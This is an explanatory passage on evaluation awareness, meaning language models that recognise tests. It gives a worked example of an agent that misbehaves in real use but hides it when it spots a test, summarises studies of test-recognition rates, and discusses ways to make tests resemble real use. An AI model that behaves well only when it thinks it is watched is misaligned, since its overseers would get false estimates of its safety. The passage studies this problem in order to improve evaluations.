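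A model's ability to recognise a test is a problem only if its policy depends on that recognition. Let $c$ stand for the cues that separate a test from real use. A trial measures $\pi(a\mid h,c_{\text{test}})$, and developers can use it to infer $\pi(a\mid h,c_{\text{live}})$ only if the two are nearly the same.

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 5% of real conversations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. Tests will then show misbehaviour in 0.5% of conversations. Running ten thousand tests instead of a hundred will measure that 0.5% more precisely, but it won't reveal the real rate of 5%. Paired trials can't correct the error either if the agent also recognises the supposedly real trials as tests.

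There is evidence that models' behaviour depends on such cues. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal signals connected with this awareness changed models' safety-related behaviour. Their own benchmark measures only whether a model can tell a test from real use when asked. If the model answers honestly, this gives an upper estimate of how often it would notice unprompted.

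### Making tests resemble real use

Regenerating real conversations addresses this problem because actual users wrote the prompts. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations. It labeled 99% to 100% of those from conventional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of those from real use. Most of the mislabeled real conversations involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of cases in the conventional alignment tests, compared with 0.12% in real use. For regenerated conversations, every such measure was within a factor of 2.6 of its value in real use.

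In that experiment, GPT-5.2 continued conversations that GPT-5.2 had begun. Li and colleagues found a flaw that appears when the earlier replies come from another company's model. All the models they tested rated conversations with Claude models as more like real use than those with GPT or Gemini models. Regenerating the last few messages, up to nine of them, did not remove this difference. A developer that reuses its own recent conversations probably avoids most of the problem, but an outside auditor who tests a Claude model on old ChatGPT conversations does not. Li and colleagues advise using real conversations from the same model family where possible, and publishing test results with a measure of how recognisable the test is.

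Developers can also build tests from past failures. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the observed failures into test cases. It reports that improvement on those cases led to safer behaviour when the model returned to use. Comparing test results with later behaviour in this way is important for any test. Such cases cover only kinds of failure already noticed, so they work best alongside a random sample of ordinary conversations.

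A small live release tests the model in real use, so developers don't need to simulate it. It has the weakness that the GPT-4o update exposed. To reduce this weakness, developers could ask a random sample of users a month later whether the advice helped, or have experts read whole conversations instead of counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A few hundred of these assessments cost far more than a few hundred ratings, but they measure something closer to what the developers want.
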